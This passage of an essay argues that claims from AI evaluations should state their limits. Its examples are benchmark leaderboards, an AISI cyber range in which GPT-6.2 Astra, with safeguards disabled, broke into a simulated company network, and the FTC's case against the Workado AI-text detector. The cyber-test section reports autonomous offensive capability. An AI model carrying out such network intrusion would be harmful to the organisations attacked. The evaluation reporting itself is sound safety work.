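The result is milder for language models than that summary suggests. Both language model benchmarks are below half, MMLU at 39% and LiveBench at 44%. The ten benchmarks also come from only seven leaderboards. One leaderboard for tabular data supplied three, and one for forecasting supplied two by scoring the same forecasts in two ways. Those five are all above 58%, while the other five range from 39% to 54%. Most of the pairs also don't include the top model, which is the one a "state of the art" claim is about.

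However, failures on MMLU were most common among the ten best models, where people are most likely to use the phrase. The top model led the runner-up by 0.07 percentage points. Adding tasks would probably not have helped, since the failure rate stayed about the same whether Oh used seven of MMLU's subjects or all 57.

Oh suggests writing "ranks first on this benchmark" instead. Because readers may still read "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority, Oh also suggests adding the share of tasks won and the size of the lead. For model A, that would be "ranks first with an average lead of 1.7 points, but loses to B on six of the ten tasks".

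### A cyber test with its conditions attached

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that models try to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports in its opening paragraphs that the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The same paragraphs explain that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect performance where safeguards are on, as in public use. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), states this condition in the second sentence of its two-sentence abstract.

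Most of the other parts of a claim are easy to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the tests ran between 10 and 13 November on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. AISI infers that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help.

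Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) names the closest claim that the test doesn't support, which is that anyone with the public version could use it to break into a real company's network. In the test, safeguards were missing, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes in a row imply, at 95% confidence, that the model would succeed in at least 78% of further attempts on Zero Energy, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The runs are strong evidence about Zero Energy, but because they all attacked that one network, they are weak evidence about what share of real company networks the model could compromise.

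The headlines left out the conditions. Constantin's headline and Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) both give the time as five hours. The fastest of the 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median. Neither headline mentions the safeguards, although Constantin mentions them directly underneath.

A claim limited to what was tested also stays true for longer. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, had evaluated GPT-6 Astra in September. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the observed capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That sentence is still true after AISI's result because it describes what happened in Irregular's tests. If Irregular had written that the model "cannot break into hardened systems", AISI's 11 successful runs with the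 same model would have made the claim look doubtful within three months.

### A claim wider than its test

In the United States, a company can get into legal trouble for a claim that goes beyond its test. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, settled such a case with Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text.

Workado advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether text came from a person or from a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard. It also said the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. But according to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The *Complaint* also says that Workado had not tested the detector on marketing copy and other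 everyday writing, which its customers mostly wanted to check.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | The students' result on academic text |
| 74.5% | Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written text that was not academic |
| 53.2% | The share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model recognised |

All three figures are in the complaint. The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, includes only one of them, the advertised 98%, in a notice that Workado must send to its customers.

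The FTC was less careful in its publicity. In April 2025 it announced that the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content was just 53 percent", and an official compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and accuracy also counts the human texts it got right. If half of the test texts were human, and the 53.2% comes from the same test as the 74.5% overall accuracy, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5, whereas a coin toss would get about half of each kind right. The comparison is fair for a customer who only wants to know whether a detector would catch an AI-written text, which is how the FTC had used it in the complaint, but as a statement about overall accuracy it is a smaller version of Workado's mistake.

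The order forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep records of why it thinks the test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases". These requirements are close to what Kane asked of people who use test scores, but they are legally binding.

Customers may never see those records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post the supporting evidence on the company's website within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, although one of its paragraphs still refers to it. Workado also settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on how closely a claim must match its test.

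Workado, which charged $49 a month for its detector, could have advertised it honestly with the results it already had: "The model behind our detector was right about 98.3% of academic texts. On other writing, its best result was 74.5%, and it missed nearly half of the AI-written texts."

### Do readers notice the limits?

Experiments on other kinds of writing suggest that wording changes what readers take away, which weakens the objection that careful scoping fails because readers skip caveats. In 2019 the psychologist Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% contained at least one generic statement, such as "introverts prefer quiet offices", with no limit of time, place or people. In further studies with 1,578 participants, readers judged findings in generic wording to be more important and more general than findings in limited wording. The equivalent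 for a benchmark is writing that a model "solves olympiad problems" when it solved 15 of 20.

Careful wording in a press release can carry over into the news, though not reliably. In 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 312 health press releases. They rewrote the headlines and main claims of some releases to match the strength of the evidence. These releases got news coverage as often as the others, 55% in both cases. Their news headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time, against 52% for the others. The difference was small partly because press offices often didn't use the new wording. When a release's headline did match the evidence, 60% of the news headlines matched too, against 32% when it didn't, but this comparison was not randomised.

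Many people now read a language model's summary instead of the original text. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 such summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models they tested broadened the claims, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models may do better.

None of these studies used benchmark scores, but they all give writers reason to state a claim's limits in the main sentence. If that sentence is "GPT-6.2 Astra can hack company networks" and a note about safeguards comes further down, people who repeat the claim will drop the note. "With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts" is harder to shorten into something false.

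One sentence can't hold eight parts, so the writer has to choose the limit that would most change what a reader does. For Workado, that limit was the word "academic". Similarly, the default view of Reuel and colleagues' database describes in plain language what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. They interviewed 12 people while designing it but have not yet studied systematically how people use it, so nobody knows how many readers take in the caveat.

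### Do narrow claims leave anything to decide with?

For the invoices, a scoped claim is more useful to a manager than "The model can process invoices" because it lets the manager estimate the cost of mistakes. If the firm receives 10,000 invoices a year, a model that is right 94% of the time will get about 600 totals wrong, and the clerks would get about 200 wrong. The manager can compare the cost of 400 more mistakes with the savings in wages, and can allow for the interval, which puts the model's mistakes anywhere from 300 to 1,000.

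Batalis also points out that being clear about what an evaluation establishes helps people see which test to run next. For example, someone could use the accountant's note about forged and duplicate invoices to plan the next test.

The complaint is stronger when the decision can't wait for another test. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences at once, according to Constantin, although AISI had not shown that the public version of the model could break into a real company. This was reasonable because attackers may find a way around the safeguards or obtain a similar model without them, and checking defences costs far less than a break-in. A hospital that wants to let a model prescribe drugs should wait for much stronger evidence, because acting too early could do more harm than waiting.

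How much evidence a decision needs depends on how bad the consequences of being wrong would be, so officials can sensibly act on a danger that nobody has demonstrated, but the wording of a claim should depend only on the evidence. A minister with twenty reports to read may need a single line, such as "assume that attackers will soon have this, and test your defences now". Because this is advice, it can go further than AISI's measurements, as long as the briefing doesn't present it as a test result.
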